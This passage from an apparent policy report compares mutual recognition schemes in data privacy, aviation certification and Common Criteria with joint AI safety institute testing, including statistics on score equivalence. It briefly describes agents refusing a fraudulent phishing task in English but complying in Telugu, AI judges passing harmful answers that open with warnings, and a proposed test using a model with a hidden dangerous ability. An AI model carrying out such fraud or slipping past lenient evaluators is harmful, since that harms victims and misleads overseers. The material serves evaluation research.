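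In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members. That left only Beth Williams, a Republican, on a five-member board that needs three for a quorum. That May, a federal judge ruled two of the dismissals unlawful (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his ruling during the government's appeal, then paused the appeal until the Supreme Court decided a similar case about the FTC. On 13 November 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) was still urging the judges to protect the board.

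The board's staff keep publishing reports under rules that the full board adopted in October 2024. In an April 2026 report, they praised Section 702 and warned that the FBI might miss threats if it searched too rarely for Americans' information. Civil liberties groups told Nextgov that a panel of one was neither independent nor a board (*Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, 2026). PCLOB's *Events and Press* page records that Williams met the responsible EU commissioner, Michael McGrath, in July 2026 to discuss the board's continuing role in the Framework.

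None of this repealed the limits on surveillance, but "essentially equivalent" protection has to work in practice, and the EU has lost much of its independent evidence on whether it does. A host would be in a similar position if the home government dismissed its safety institute's outside auditors. The institute might keep testing as carefully as before, but the host would have to rely on the institute's own account.

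### The FTC ruling and the position in late 2026

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will. The FTC still enforces companies' promises under the Framework, and the adequacy decision cites the commissioners' protection from dismissal. noyb counted 259 references to the FTC in the adequacy decision and called on the European Commission to withdraw it in an orderly way. The chair of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, instead asked the European Commission to assess closely whether the ruling affected the Framework (Talus (2026), in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*).

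Christakis and colleagues reply that the ruling does not extend to the Data Protection Review Court. They argue that the Supreme Court limited Congress's power to restrict the president but did not stop the executive from restricting itself. The Court also left open whether judges outside the ordinary federal courts may have protection from dismissal. Christakis and colleagues take no position on whether the FTC is still independent enough. If the Framework were struck down only because the FTC lacked independence, they expect transfers under the standard clauses to continue, because those transfers never depended on the FTC.

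Christakis and his co-authors have an interest in this design because they proposed it in 2022, but their reading of the ruling is careful. Still, it doesn't settle whether the review court is independent in practice, since a judge who is legally secure may still be influenced by what happened to the members of the oversight board.

As of 19 November 2026, the Framework was in force with more than 3,700 participating organisations, and the Court of Justice had not decided Latombe's appeal. Duball (2026) reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that a Commission official described the consequences of *Slaughter* as under "ongoing assessment", while her American counterpart saw no practical impact. Schrems was preparing another challenge but had not filed it. If it reaches the Court of Justice through a national court, as his earlier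 cases did, the judges can consider everything that has changed since 2023.

### Does the EU ask more of others than of its own members?

American critics have a fair complaint about double standards. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so when a French or German agency taps a cable itself, the Court of Justice cannot hold it to the standard it applied to the NSA.

The complaint is weaker where a government obtains data through companies. In *La Quadrature du Net*, less than three months after the second *Schrems* judgment, the Court held that EU law applies when a member state makes telecoms companies store or hand over data, even for national security. The United States also obtains data through companies under Section 702. When member states intercept data directly, they are subject to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled against Britain's bulk interception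 in 2021, partly because no independent body had authorised it beforehand. The General Court did not require such approval from the United States in *Latombe*, so on this point the EU currently requires less of the United States than the European Convention on Human Rights requires of its members.

The United States has also set a condition. Europeans can use the complaints procedure only because the US attorney general designated the EU countries as "qualifying states", after considering how their laws protect Americans' data from European intelligence agencies. A host that demands independent auditors at a foreign safety institute should likewise expect questions about its own institute.

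### Can the Commission judge fairly?

The Commission is responsible for trade as well as privacy, and a finding against the United States would disrupt thousands of businesses. *Equivalence as Emerging Principle of EU External Relations Law* concludes that economic considerations undoubtedly influenced the Commission's adequacy decisions on the United States and led it to accept guarantees that were not always strict. The Commission also negotiated special arrangements for the United States. Saluste argues that adequacy decisions count as recognition under world trade law, which restricts favouritism between countries, yet the EU had notified none of them to the World Trade Organization.

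The Court of Justice reviews the Commission's findings strictly and has twice overruled it, but this check is slow. Safe Harbour lasted 15 years and Privacy Shield four, and seven years passed between Schrems's first complaint and the second judgment. After seven years, Heron would be long obsolete. An AI host would do better to let a body with no responsibility for trade suspend recognition as soon as serious evidence appears, and to let outside researchers bring it that evidence.

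### Changing American law without American consent

The Commission could judge American law without American agreement. The Court of Justice only stopped European companies from relying on the Commission's decision, and never ordered the United States to do anything. The United States still rewrote its surveillance rules and created a new review body, and both changes closely match the defects the Court had identified. American companies wanted a dependable supply of European data, which gave their government a strong reason to act.

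The protections for Europeans still rest on the executive order and the regulation, a less far-reaching change than a new statute would have been. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, its reforms dealt mainly with the FBI's searches. The US government could accept the protections more easily because it changed its own rules and let no European inspectors into its agencies. A home government might reform its safety institute on the same terms. The host would then depend on a watchdog inside the home jurisdiction, and would need to decide in advance how to respond if the home government dismisses that watchdog's members.

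## Recognising technical tests: aircraft and computer security

Aviation regulators and computer security agencies have accepted foreign examinations of products for decades. An AI safety institute's work is more like theirs than like a court's, because these regulators and agencies check whether one product meets a technical standard, whereas the courts asked whether a whole legal system protects rights. The aviation system has also failed badly. In 2018 and 2019, 346 people died in two crashes of the same airliner model, which European regulators had approved while relying heavily on American work.

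### How one authority certifies and another validates

A new airliner needs a *type certificate*, an official approval of its design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues it for aircraft designed in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so for aircraft designed in the EU. If Boeing wants to sell an aircraft in Europe, EASA must approve the design too. It does this by *validating* the American certificate, which means checking that the design meets European rules while relying on the FAA's findings for much of the evidence. For an Airbus, the two authorities swap roles.

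GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (2022), a comparison by the US Congress's audit office, traces this arrangement to a 2008 agreement between the United States and the EU. Each side kept the right to set and enforce its own standards, but both declared that their rules and practices were compatible enough for each to accept the other's results. Officials on both sides told GAO that this frees scarce staff for the areas that matter most to safety.

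The FAA's and EASA's standards were very similar, but the two authorities checked manufacturers' work differently. The FAA checked whether the manufacturer's file was complete and looked at decisions in high-risk areas, but it did not usually re-examine the technical reasoning behind those decisions. EASA's engineers did examine the reasoning, choosing what to look at according to risk. GAO could not tell whether either approach produced safer aircraft.

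### What the FAA left to Boeing

American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the FAA invited outsiders to review how delegation had worked for that aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) had 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, including those of China, Indonesia and the EU. A former head of the US accident investigation board chaired it. The members spent two weeks reading certification documents that Boeing held.

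JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) criticised how little the FAA could see of the work it delegated to Boeing, rather than delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's authorised unit, while the FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. The FAA at first let Boeing accept about 40% of the project's certification plans on the FAA's behalf, and delegated more as work went on. This came to include the safety documents for the system later implicated in the crashes, which the FAA had originally kept under its own control.

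JATR also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made decisions on the FAA's behalf. These employees had to try to resolve difficulties inside Boeing before going to the FAA's specialists.

EASA was therefore relying on the FAA, which was relying on Boeing, in a chain much like the one in *Avotiņš*.

### The system that Europe did not examine

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that moved part of the aircraft's tail to push the nose down. Boeing first designed it for certain high-speed manoeuvres. In flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall, so it extended MCAS to low speeds.

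Boeing did not update its safety assessment when the software requirements changed. According to JATR, the assessment covered revision C, which contained only high-speed values, but the aircraft went into service with revision E. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case. It also assumed that pilots would correct the aircraft after each mistaken activation, so several activations would be no worse than one. Its engineers did not think of MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already had a version of it.

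MCAS could act on a single sensor measuring the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so one faulty sensor could set it off. Boeing scattered the description of the system across several documents, which made it hard for the FAA to see how much authority the software had. The description of MCAS was removed entirely from the draft pilots' manual, and the FAA board that decided on pilot training was not fully aware of the system. JATR's members believed closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

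EASA validated the aircraft in March 2017, the same month the FAA certified it. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that the agency's team concentrated on novelties that others had pointed out to it and on differences between European and American rules. The team examined subjects including the new engines, the electronically controlled wing spoilers and the cockpit displays. But nobody had adequately presented MCAS to EASA as either novel or critical.

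A host that samples by risk needs to know where the risks are, and in this case its information came from the company and the authority it was supposed to be checking. Similarly, if Heron's developer describes a new ability to control laboratory software as a small extension of an old feature, a validating institute may spend its limited time on something else.

Lack of information was only part of EASA's trouble. Its original validation covered the rules on electrical wiring, yet its later review found that the wiring to the tail controls broke those rules. A host's second check can miss problems even in areas the host knows to examine.

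### Two crashes and three days in March

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. A different crew had the same problem on the same aircraft the day before, but they switched off the electric controls for the tail and landed safely.

On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to give pilots a procedure for this failure. EASA endorsed the directive and published it the same day. Neither authority grounded the aircraft.

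On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Its left sensor had read 74.5 degrees while the right one read 15.3. China ordered its airlines to stop flying the aircraft on 11 March. That day the FAA told foreign authorities only that it was reviewing planned changes to MCAS. EASA suspended all 737 MAX flights on 12 March, including those by foreign airlines into Europe. Canada and the United States followed on 13 March.

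China was in a trade war with the United States at the time, so its motives were open to question, but Europe's regulator, EASA, reached the same decision a day later. EASA acted because the evidence suggested that the two accidents had similar causes. It had not proved that the design was unsafe, and the Ethiopian investigation had barely begun.

The threshold for suspending recognition was therefore far lower than in the German or Strasbourg courts. That makes sense for an aircraft, because a mistaken grounding costs money for a few weeks, while a mistaken decision to keep flying may kill hundreds of people. Grounding also required no expertise in MCAS and no permission from the FAA, so EASA could stop the flights first and do the difficult technical work afterwards.

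### Back in service, on different terms

That work took EASA more than 20 months. The FAA cleared the aircraft first, on 18 November 2020. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25* cites the FAA's summary from that day, which identified six design issues and one maintenance issue for Boeing to correct. Brazil and Canada followed, and EASA gave its approval on 27 January 2021. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) noted that some EASA member states had not yet lifted their own bans. China approved the changes in December 2021, but its airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023.

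EASA had cooperated with the FAA throughout but insisted on reaching its own conclusions. Its executive director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that his staff had "started from scratch" on the flight controls, as Aviation Today (2021) reported. They audited Boeing and the supplier of the flight control computer, flew the aircraft and repeated failure tests in a simulator. Some of the simulator results differed from those Boeing had recorded as expected, and EASA could not have discovered this just by reading the file.

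EASA also imposed limits of its own. Boeing had assumed that pilots would notice certain autopilot failures within half a second. EASA thought the evidence for this was too weak, so it allowed one second and changed the minimum height for using the autopilot. It also banned a type of landing approach that depends on very precise navigation, because Boeing had not properly tested how sensor failures would affect it and EASA's own tests were not fully satisfactory. Aviation Week's *The Growing Regulatory Divide From The 737 MAX's Return* counted seven further items that Boeing agreed to deal with after the aircraft's return, while the FAA had prioritised the immediate safety issues.

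Even this review was not completely independent. To assess one failure of the tail controls, EASA relied partly on tests by other authorities, because the pandemic had limited its pilots' access to Boeing's engineering simulator. It planned to finish the work later. A safety institute that wants to resume its own review of Heron could face the same problem, since the developer may control the only equipment that can run the full test.

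### How European validation changed

Before the crashes, Europe had been steadily reducing its checks on American aircraft. Ky told the European Parliament in September 2019 that foreign authorities would want "a second opinion" in future (AIN, 2019). In January 2021 he said that EASA had stopped reducing its checks and would do more independent review. According to The National, the change also applied to aircraft from Canada and Brazil, whose authorities had not originally certified the 737 MAX design.

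The FAA was uneasy about this. AIN's *Dickson* (2021) describes letters in which the FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, assured two members of Congress that he took Ky's remarks seriously and was working to keep European practice consistent with the 2008 agreement. Because a home authority can treat extra checks as a breach, an agreement on AI evaluations would have to state plainly how much checking the host may do.

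The present US-EU rules sort projects into two classes. FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* lists Revision 7 of the validation procedures, in force since 18 November 2023 and amended in June 2025. The host approves a *Basic* project without its own technical review, but may examine selected parts of a *Non-Basic* one. EASA (2024) quotes the rule that new type certificates are Non-Basic, except those for piston engines and propellers that need no special treatment under the rules. A major change to an existing aircraft is also Non-Basic if it affects anything on the host's list of safety concerns. EASA has added system safety, which Boeing assessed wrongly for MCAS, to its list for large American aircraft.

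Europe withdrew its trust only in part. In FAA and EASA's *Simplified Validation Process for CS/Part 23/27 Low-Risk Products*, which covers small aeroplanes and helicopters, the two authorities agree to rely extensively on each other so that they can concentrate on innovative and riskier designs. The division into Basic and Non-Basic projects predates Revision 7, so the main change was in how EASA used its right to review.

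EASA also tied some of its demands to Boeing's next approval. In 2021 Boeing agreed to add a better safeguard against faulty angle-of-attack readings to the 737 MAX 10, the largest version of the aircraft, and then to the MAX aircraft already flying. EASA planned to check several improvements in Boeing's safety analysis when it validated the MAX 10. The FAA certified that version on 20 October 2026, after a late software problem had briefly put the approval in doubt, according to *FAA vor Zulassung der Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026). Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that the approval triggered new safety requirements across the MAX fleet. An AI host could likewise tie demands to the approval of a developer's next model, provided the developer still wants access to the host's market by then.

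### Common Criteria: recognising a security certificate

Governments that buy firewalls, smart cards or operating systems want evidence that these products are secure, and many use the *Common Criteria*, an international standard for security evaluations. The manufacturer writes a *security target*, a document describing the protections it claims the product has. A commercial laboratory, usually paid by the manufacturer, then tests those claims. The laboratory needs accreditation and a licence from a national certifying body, which supervises its work and issues the certificate.

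The roughly thirty member countries of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's certificates, so a manufacturer needs only one evaluation. Some members, including the United States, Germany, Japan and India, issue certificates, while others only accept them. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019. It still benefits from foreign ones, but it no longer runs a certifying body that would keep British staff in practice.

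Certificates traditionally carry an *evaluation assurance level* from 1 to 7. The level indicates how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, but does not directly measure how hard the product is to attack. A level 4 certificate for modest claims may be less useful than a level 2 certificate for demanding ones.

The original arrangement of May 2000 recognised certificates up to level 4. A new version, ratified on 8 September 2014, reduced this to level 2 for most products, though older certificates kept their recognition. BSI, the German cybersecurity agency that issues certificates, explains in *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* that members also recognise certificates based on a *collaborative protection profile*. This is a specification that several countries and companies write together for one kind of product, such as a firewall. It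 sets the claims that every such product must meet and how laboratories should test them.

The members narrowed the arrangement because they wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce at a reasonable cost. The higher levels depend more on the evaluator's judgement, and a certificate from a lenient laboratory looks the same as one from a strict laboratory. Safety institutes would have good reason to start with similarly narrow recognition. They could recognise each other's results on one virology test with an agreed protocol long before they recognised a general finding that Heron is safe.

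A smaller group of European countries recognised each other's certificates at higher levels, particularly for smart cards and similar devices, under an agreement known as SOG-IS. The EU has since adopted a common scheme, EUCC, which builds on that agreement, according to the regulation's text in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*. Governments seem willing to accept more searching evaluations from a few partners they know well than from thirty.

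### The security exception and the countries outside

The arrangement lets a member refuse a certificate where recognition would conflict with its law, and it has a specific exception for classified information. An earlier Common Criteria text allows a member to refuse a certificate for a product that will protect such information, but "in respect of that application only". A defence ministry can therefore insist on its own tests of a firewall, without having to accuse the foreign certifier of anything, while the rest of the government accepts the certificate.

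This exception is a sensible way to protect sovereignty when most uses of a product are ordinary, but it would be harder to contain for frontier models. A test of whether Heron helps people make a virus more transmissible concerns national security no matter who uses the model, so a host could invoke the exception for almost every evaluation that matters. An AI agreement would need to define the exception by how the model is used, as the Common Criteria text does, and not by the subject of the test.

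China and Russia have adopted versions of the Common Criteria as national standards, but they do not belong to the arrangement and certify security products through their own state systems. Since 2010 China has required its own certification for several kinds of security product that its government buys, and foreign companies feared that the testers would demand their source code. A member that issues certificates has to open its certifying body to foreign assessors, and every member is expected to rely on foreign testers for ordinary products, though it can still protect classified systems. Governments that suspect foreign technology of containing deliberate weaknesses are unlikely to accept these conditions, and Western governments have the same suspicion of Chinese and Russian products.

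A shared technical standard was therefore not enough to produce recognition between adversaries. The JATR shows that narrower cooperation is possible. Chinese officials helped review an American certification only months after China had grounded the aircraft. They had a specific failure to investigate, and the FAA had invited them.

### What each system accepts

EASA accepts the FAA's *findings of compliance*, which are determinations that a part of the design meets a particular rule. These findings are enough for approval in a Basic project, while in a Non-Basic project EASA adds its own examination. In both cases EASA makes the final decision and can attach limits to it, as it did for the 737 MAX.

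Members of the Common Criteria arrangement accept one another's conclusions that a product does what its security target claims. They do not assess foreign laboratories themselves. Germany, for example, relies on a Japanese laboratory because Japan's certifying body supervises it, and relies on that body because other members have assessed it. A certificate does not give anyone the right to sell the product. A government may recognise a foreign certificate and still buy a different product if the certified claims do not cover what it needs.

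Neither system recognises a test result without also relying on the institution behind it. A host that accepted Heron's 62% would likewise be accepting the home institute's competence and supervision. The aviation approach suits frontier AI models better at present, because it lets the host examine selected areas and impose conditions. The Common Criteria approach requires much less work from the host, but it depends on agreed tests that hardly exist yet for AI.

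### When the product changes after approval

An aircraft design may stay in service for decades with occasional changes, whereas an AI company may update a model several times a year. Aircraft and computer security certification both have ways to deal with change, and each has a known weakness.

A Common Criteria certificate applies to an exact version of a product in a stated configuration. If the manufacturer changes the product, it sends the certifying body an analysis of the effects. The body can extend the certificate for a minor change but requires a new evaluation for a major one. This keeps the certificate accurate, but installing an urgent security update can leave a customer with an uncertified product. The arrangement partly addresses this problem by recognising evaluations of *flaw remediation*, the manufacturer's procedure for receiving reports of faults and correcting them.

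Aviation authorities monitor a design for as long as it flies. They collect reports of problems, order repairs and can ground aircraft. They are weaker at assessing how small changes add up. Under the Changed Product Rule, Boeing could certify some unchanged parts of the 737 MAX against older requirements, including some from 1967. EASA notes that the latest standard would have required a modern, centralised system of cockpit warnings. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, but that the rule did not adequately address cumulative effects or how new and old systems interacted.

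A recognition agreement for Heron could specify the exact version tested, as the Common Criteria does, and require continuing supervision, as aviation does. It should also list in advance the changes that require a new test, such as further training, weaker filters or access to new tools. The developer should not decide whether a change is important, because Boeing made that judgement about MCAS at low speed and got it wrong. The host would also need a full retest at fixed intervals, in case many minor updates have together produced a different model.

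Withdrawal could be faster than in aviation if the company runs Heron on its own computers, because it can switch off access within minutes. If the company has published the weights, the host cannot disable copies that people have already downloaded, so the host would have to do much more of its checking before release.

### Does peer assessment find weak certifiers?

Before a new certifying body can issue certificates that other Common Criteria members will recognise, experts from existing members observe it at work on a real evaluation. They repeat the assessment, normally every five years. EUCC likewise requires peer assessment of bodies that issue certificates at its highest level.

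There is little public evidence that peer assessment catches poor certifiers. The detailed findings are generally confidential, and it is hard to find a case in which a body lost its status because of an assessment. Weak bodies may improve quietly or never apply, but assessors also face pressure not to criticise a partner, as is usual in mutual arrangements. The 2014 narrowing suggests that peer assessment had not made certificates at levels 3 and 4 comparable enough for members to keep relying on them.

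Evaluators have also missed serious flaws. In 2024 the French researcher Thomas Roche showed that someone with physical access to certain Infineon security chips could extract a secret key. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels, which go beyond what the worldwide arrangement recognises. The case shows that several competent bodies using similar methods can all miss the same flaw, though it does not prove that any certifier was careless. Peer assessors would be unlikely to notice such a flaw if they only checked that everyone had followed the procedure.

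The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) is evidence that foreign experts can diagnose a weak certifier. Within about five months, its members identified the shortage of staff, the pressure on Boeing's employees and the outdated safety assessment. They had access to the documents for one product and a strong reason to look for mistakes. But they started after both 737 MAX crashes, and EASA also found the weaknesses in Boeing's safety process only during its later investigation.

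A fairer trial of peer assessment would give certifiers a problem whose answer the assessors already know. The members of NAAIMES could train a model with a hidden dangerous ability, send it to each institute without saying what the ability is, and see who finds it. They would learn more from this than from inspecting procedures or running ordinary joint tests, where two institutes may get different scores and nobody knows which is right.

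## When several safety institutes run the same test

The members of NAAIMES have published three joint tests since 2024. These are the closest thing AI evaluation has to the peer assessments in which computer security certifiers check each other's work. The members wanted to learn whether their methods agreed, so they mostly used open-weight models, which anyone can download, and public questions. Institutes that thought they were running the same test sometimes got quite different scores.

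### The pilot of November 2024

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. The third benchmark, which only the American institute ran, covers 14 languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy for current models, but accepted this because it wanted to study the testing process.

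| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) | Set-up for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, then 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The institutes exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and that they had set different limits on how much the model could write. A model that reaches the limit before giving its answer gets no credit.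 After the teams debugged the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

The model had not changed, so the software around it caused the whole 6.3-point difference. If Singapore had tested alone and the other governments had recognised its result, the 89.9 figure would probably have gone uncorrected. The institutes found the error because they had duplicated each other's work, which recognition is meant to avoid.

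Institutes that run the same test look for bugs when their scores disagree, so they may never notice a mistake that they all make, or one that happens to make their scores agree. The participants discussed *pre-registration*, in which evaluators write down their method before the test. This makes it harder to keep adjusting the code until the scores match.

The SQuAD2.0 scores differed by up to 9.4 points, although nobody had made a mistake. An F1 score rises when an answer contains the right words and falls when it contains surplus ones. The American team had spent extra time refining its prompts to get a high score, while the other two teams gave only basic instructions. The American score is therefore the best of the three estimates of what the model can do, and the British score may be closer to what a casual user would see. A host worried about misuse should want the higher score. The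 institutes found it useful to report how the scores varied across prompting strategies, which gives a host more information than an average would.

### How close is close enough?

To decide whether two scores are equivalent, a host needs a *margin*, the largest difference that would not change its decision. It should choose the margin before seeing the scores. According to AISI, the French institute similarly advises evaluators with limited resources to begin by asking which decision their work will inform and what result would change it.

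The usual method is then to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the scores, and to treat them as equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin. This amounts to two tests, one against each end of the margin, each with a 5% risk of wrongly declaring equivalence.

The corrected GSM8K scores from Britain and the United States make a good example. The pilot report does not define its ± values, but they are probably *standard errors*, which measure how much a score would typically vary with a different sample of questions. GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 questions, and the textbook formula for that number gives 0.6 and 0.5, the same as the published values. The scores differ by 1.6 points. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

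√(0.6² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.78

and the 90% interval is 1.6 ± 1.645 × 0.78, or about 0.3 to 2.9 points.

Equivalence fails with a margin of 2 points, because the true difference could be as large as 2.9, but it holds with a margin of 3 points. The ± values might instead be the half-widths of 95% intervals. The standard errors would then be about half as large and the interval would run from 0.9 to 2.3, which gives the same result at both margins.

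The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because both institutes gave the same questions to the same model. If the model gets a question wrong in one run, it will probably get it wrong in the other, which makes the true interval narrower than the calculated one. But even if the model failed every question in the British run that it had failed in the American run, the interval would still reach about 2.2 points, which exceeds the 2-point margin.

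Checking only for "no significant difference" between the scores is a much weaker test than checking that they agree within a margin. Suppose two institutes each ask Heron 50 virology questions, and it scores 62% in one test and 54% in the other. The 8-point difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from −11 to 27 points, so the institutes cannot rule out a gap of 25 points. The fewer questions they ask, the easier it is to find no significant difference. Conversely, the GSM8K scores are equivalent at a margin of 3 points, even though their 1.6-point difference is just large enough to be statistically significant.

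Many safety tests have too few questions to prove equivalence from total scores alone. If the host repeated all 300 of Heron's questions and also got 62%, the 90% interval for the difference would still be plus or minus 6.5 points. Each institute would need about 1,400 questions to narrow that to plus or minus 3 points.

Comparing the results question by question narrows the interval without adding questions. If Heron's two runs have the same outcome on 270 of the 300 questions and the other 30 split evenly, the interval shrinks to about 3 points either way. A host should therefore ask for the result on every question, identified by number if the wording is secret.

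### Ten languages and an unreliable judge

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, held up in ten languages. Singapore and Japan led it, and participants translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and *jailbreaking*, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Both people and a third AI model graded the responses.

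*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports that human markers accepted on average 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. The human markers and the AI judge disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge accepted a response because it opened with a warning, even though it then gave harmful help.

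On one set of 400 Japanese prompts, these errors all went in one direction. The judge accepted many responses that human markers had found unacceptable, but never rejected one they had accepted. It caught only 41 of the first model's 81 unacceptable responses and 11 of the second model's 30. An institute that relied on this judge would have reported that about 10% of the first model's responses were unacceptable, while human markers put the figure at 20% for the same responses.

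Human markers also disagreed with one another. When a prompt asked how a rogue agent had disabled copyright enforcement, the model gave similar answers in English and French. The English marker thought the answer too vague to act on, but the French marker did not. The Canadian team found that the law could invalidate a question. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

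The same difficulty arises with more serious harms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that an output may carry little risk in one setting and be dangerous in another, depending on local infrastructure and who the attackers are. A host could handle this by accepting the home institute's record of the model's outputs and regrading a sample by its own standards.

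Some of the mismatch is easy to remove. In a cybersecurity strand led by Britain, the institutes agreed on their prompts and software before they started. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this made their review faster than in the pilot. The summary also warns against treating the results as a sign that any model is unsafe or fit for release.

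### Agents, and faults in the test itself

The third exercise, in July 2025, dealt with *agents*, AI systems that plan a task and carry it out with tools such as email or a web browser. In a strand led by Singapore, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. All the tasks involved fraud or leaking sensitive information. To pass, an agent had to refuse a malicious task or complete a harmless one without doing damage.

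*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports pass rates between 33% and 57% for one agent and between 14% and 35% for the other, depending on the language. AI judges did worse in this exercise than in the second, though the tasks and models were different. UK AISI's summary of the results, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that one judge disagreed with human markers on about 23% of cases and the other on about 28%. For most languages, the judges were more lenient than the markers.

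A safeguard could work in one language and fail in another. Kenya contributed a task in which the agent had to pose as customer service for Safaricom, a Kenyan telecoms company, and send customers a fake link for changing their mobile-money PIN. Both agents refused in English and complied in Telugu. Heron's filters were tested only in English, so they could also fail in other languages.

The pass rates are hard to interpret because they mix safety with skill. Leaking a password counted as a failure, but so did failing a harmless task by misusing a tool. In Farsi, agents often started a harmful task but could not finish it because they struggled with the translated tools. The Canadian team expected such agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved. Two institutes could therefore report the same pass rate and draw opposite conclusions about the danger.

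In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office gave two other models hacking puzzles from public benchmarks and changed the settings one at a time. Most of the changes made little difference. Doubling each attempt's allowance from 2.5 million to 5 million *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, produced almost no extra solutions. When testers removed a programming tool, the models usually found another way to run the same code. This is encouraging for recognition because it suggests that two institutes don't have to match every setting. But the exercise covered only two models, and Seah and colleagues warn that a more capable one might make better use of a larger allowance.

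*Temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is, did matter for one of the models. As the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on one benchmark fell by about 39%, while Model F was much less sensitive. Yet the report's key findings and UK AISI's summary both name Model F as the one that declined. The detailed analysis indicates that it was Model E. A host that had recognised the evaluation based on the summary would have adjusted the settings for the wrong model.

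The test environment was faulty. An automated search found signs of technical trouble, such as missing files or failed connections, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one puzzle said to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and this caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another puzzle, both models failed all ten attempts, probably because the test machine could not download a file that any web browser could reach. If several institutes had used this environment, their scores would have agreed closely and understated what the models could do.

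### Who ran the models

The three exercises provide less evidence about comparability than the number of participants suggests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces what each of the ten members did. In every exercise, the lead institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools. Other members mostly translated, marked responses or wrote tasks, though several also ran their own tests. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises, so national wealth does not fully explain the division of work. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and the researchers found no later published one.

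The clearest comparison of separate runs by different institutes is therefore still the pilot, which used easy questions and a model from 2024. Who runs the tests matters for recognition, because an institute that has only marked other people's results may not be able to resume its own testing when it stops trusting a partner. Marking does build useful expertise, however. The AI judges in the agent exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and showing this required people who knew those languages.

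### The guidance of July 2026

NAAIMES turned some of these lessons into its *Best Practice* guidance, which deals separately with how a model produces its answers and how evaluators mark them. Marking should always follow the same criteria. Prompts and settings may vary if the aim is to measure the most a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. This guidance would have prevented the argument over SQuAD2.0 if the three institutes had agreed on their aim.

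The guidance also tells evaluators to keep full logs, record the exact versions of the model and test, check AI judges against human graders, and report the uncertainty in their scores. A host could use these records to find a problem like Singapore's without rerunning the whole test.

Another recommendation is to try a few questions first, check that the scores are broadly consistent with the developer's own or with other published results, and investigate any large discrepancy. This is a sensible way to catch a broken set-up, but a host should be wary of it, because an institute that looks for errors only when it disagrees with the developer will tend to end up agreeing with the developer.

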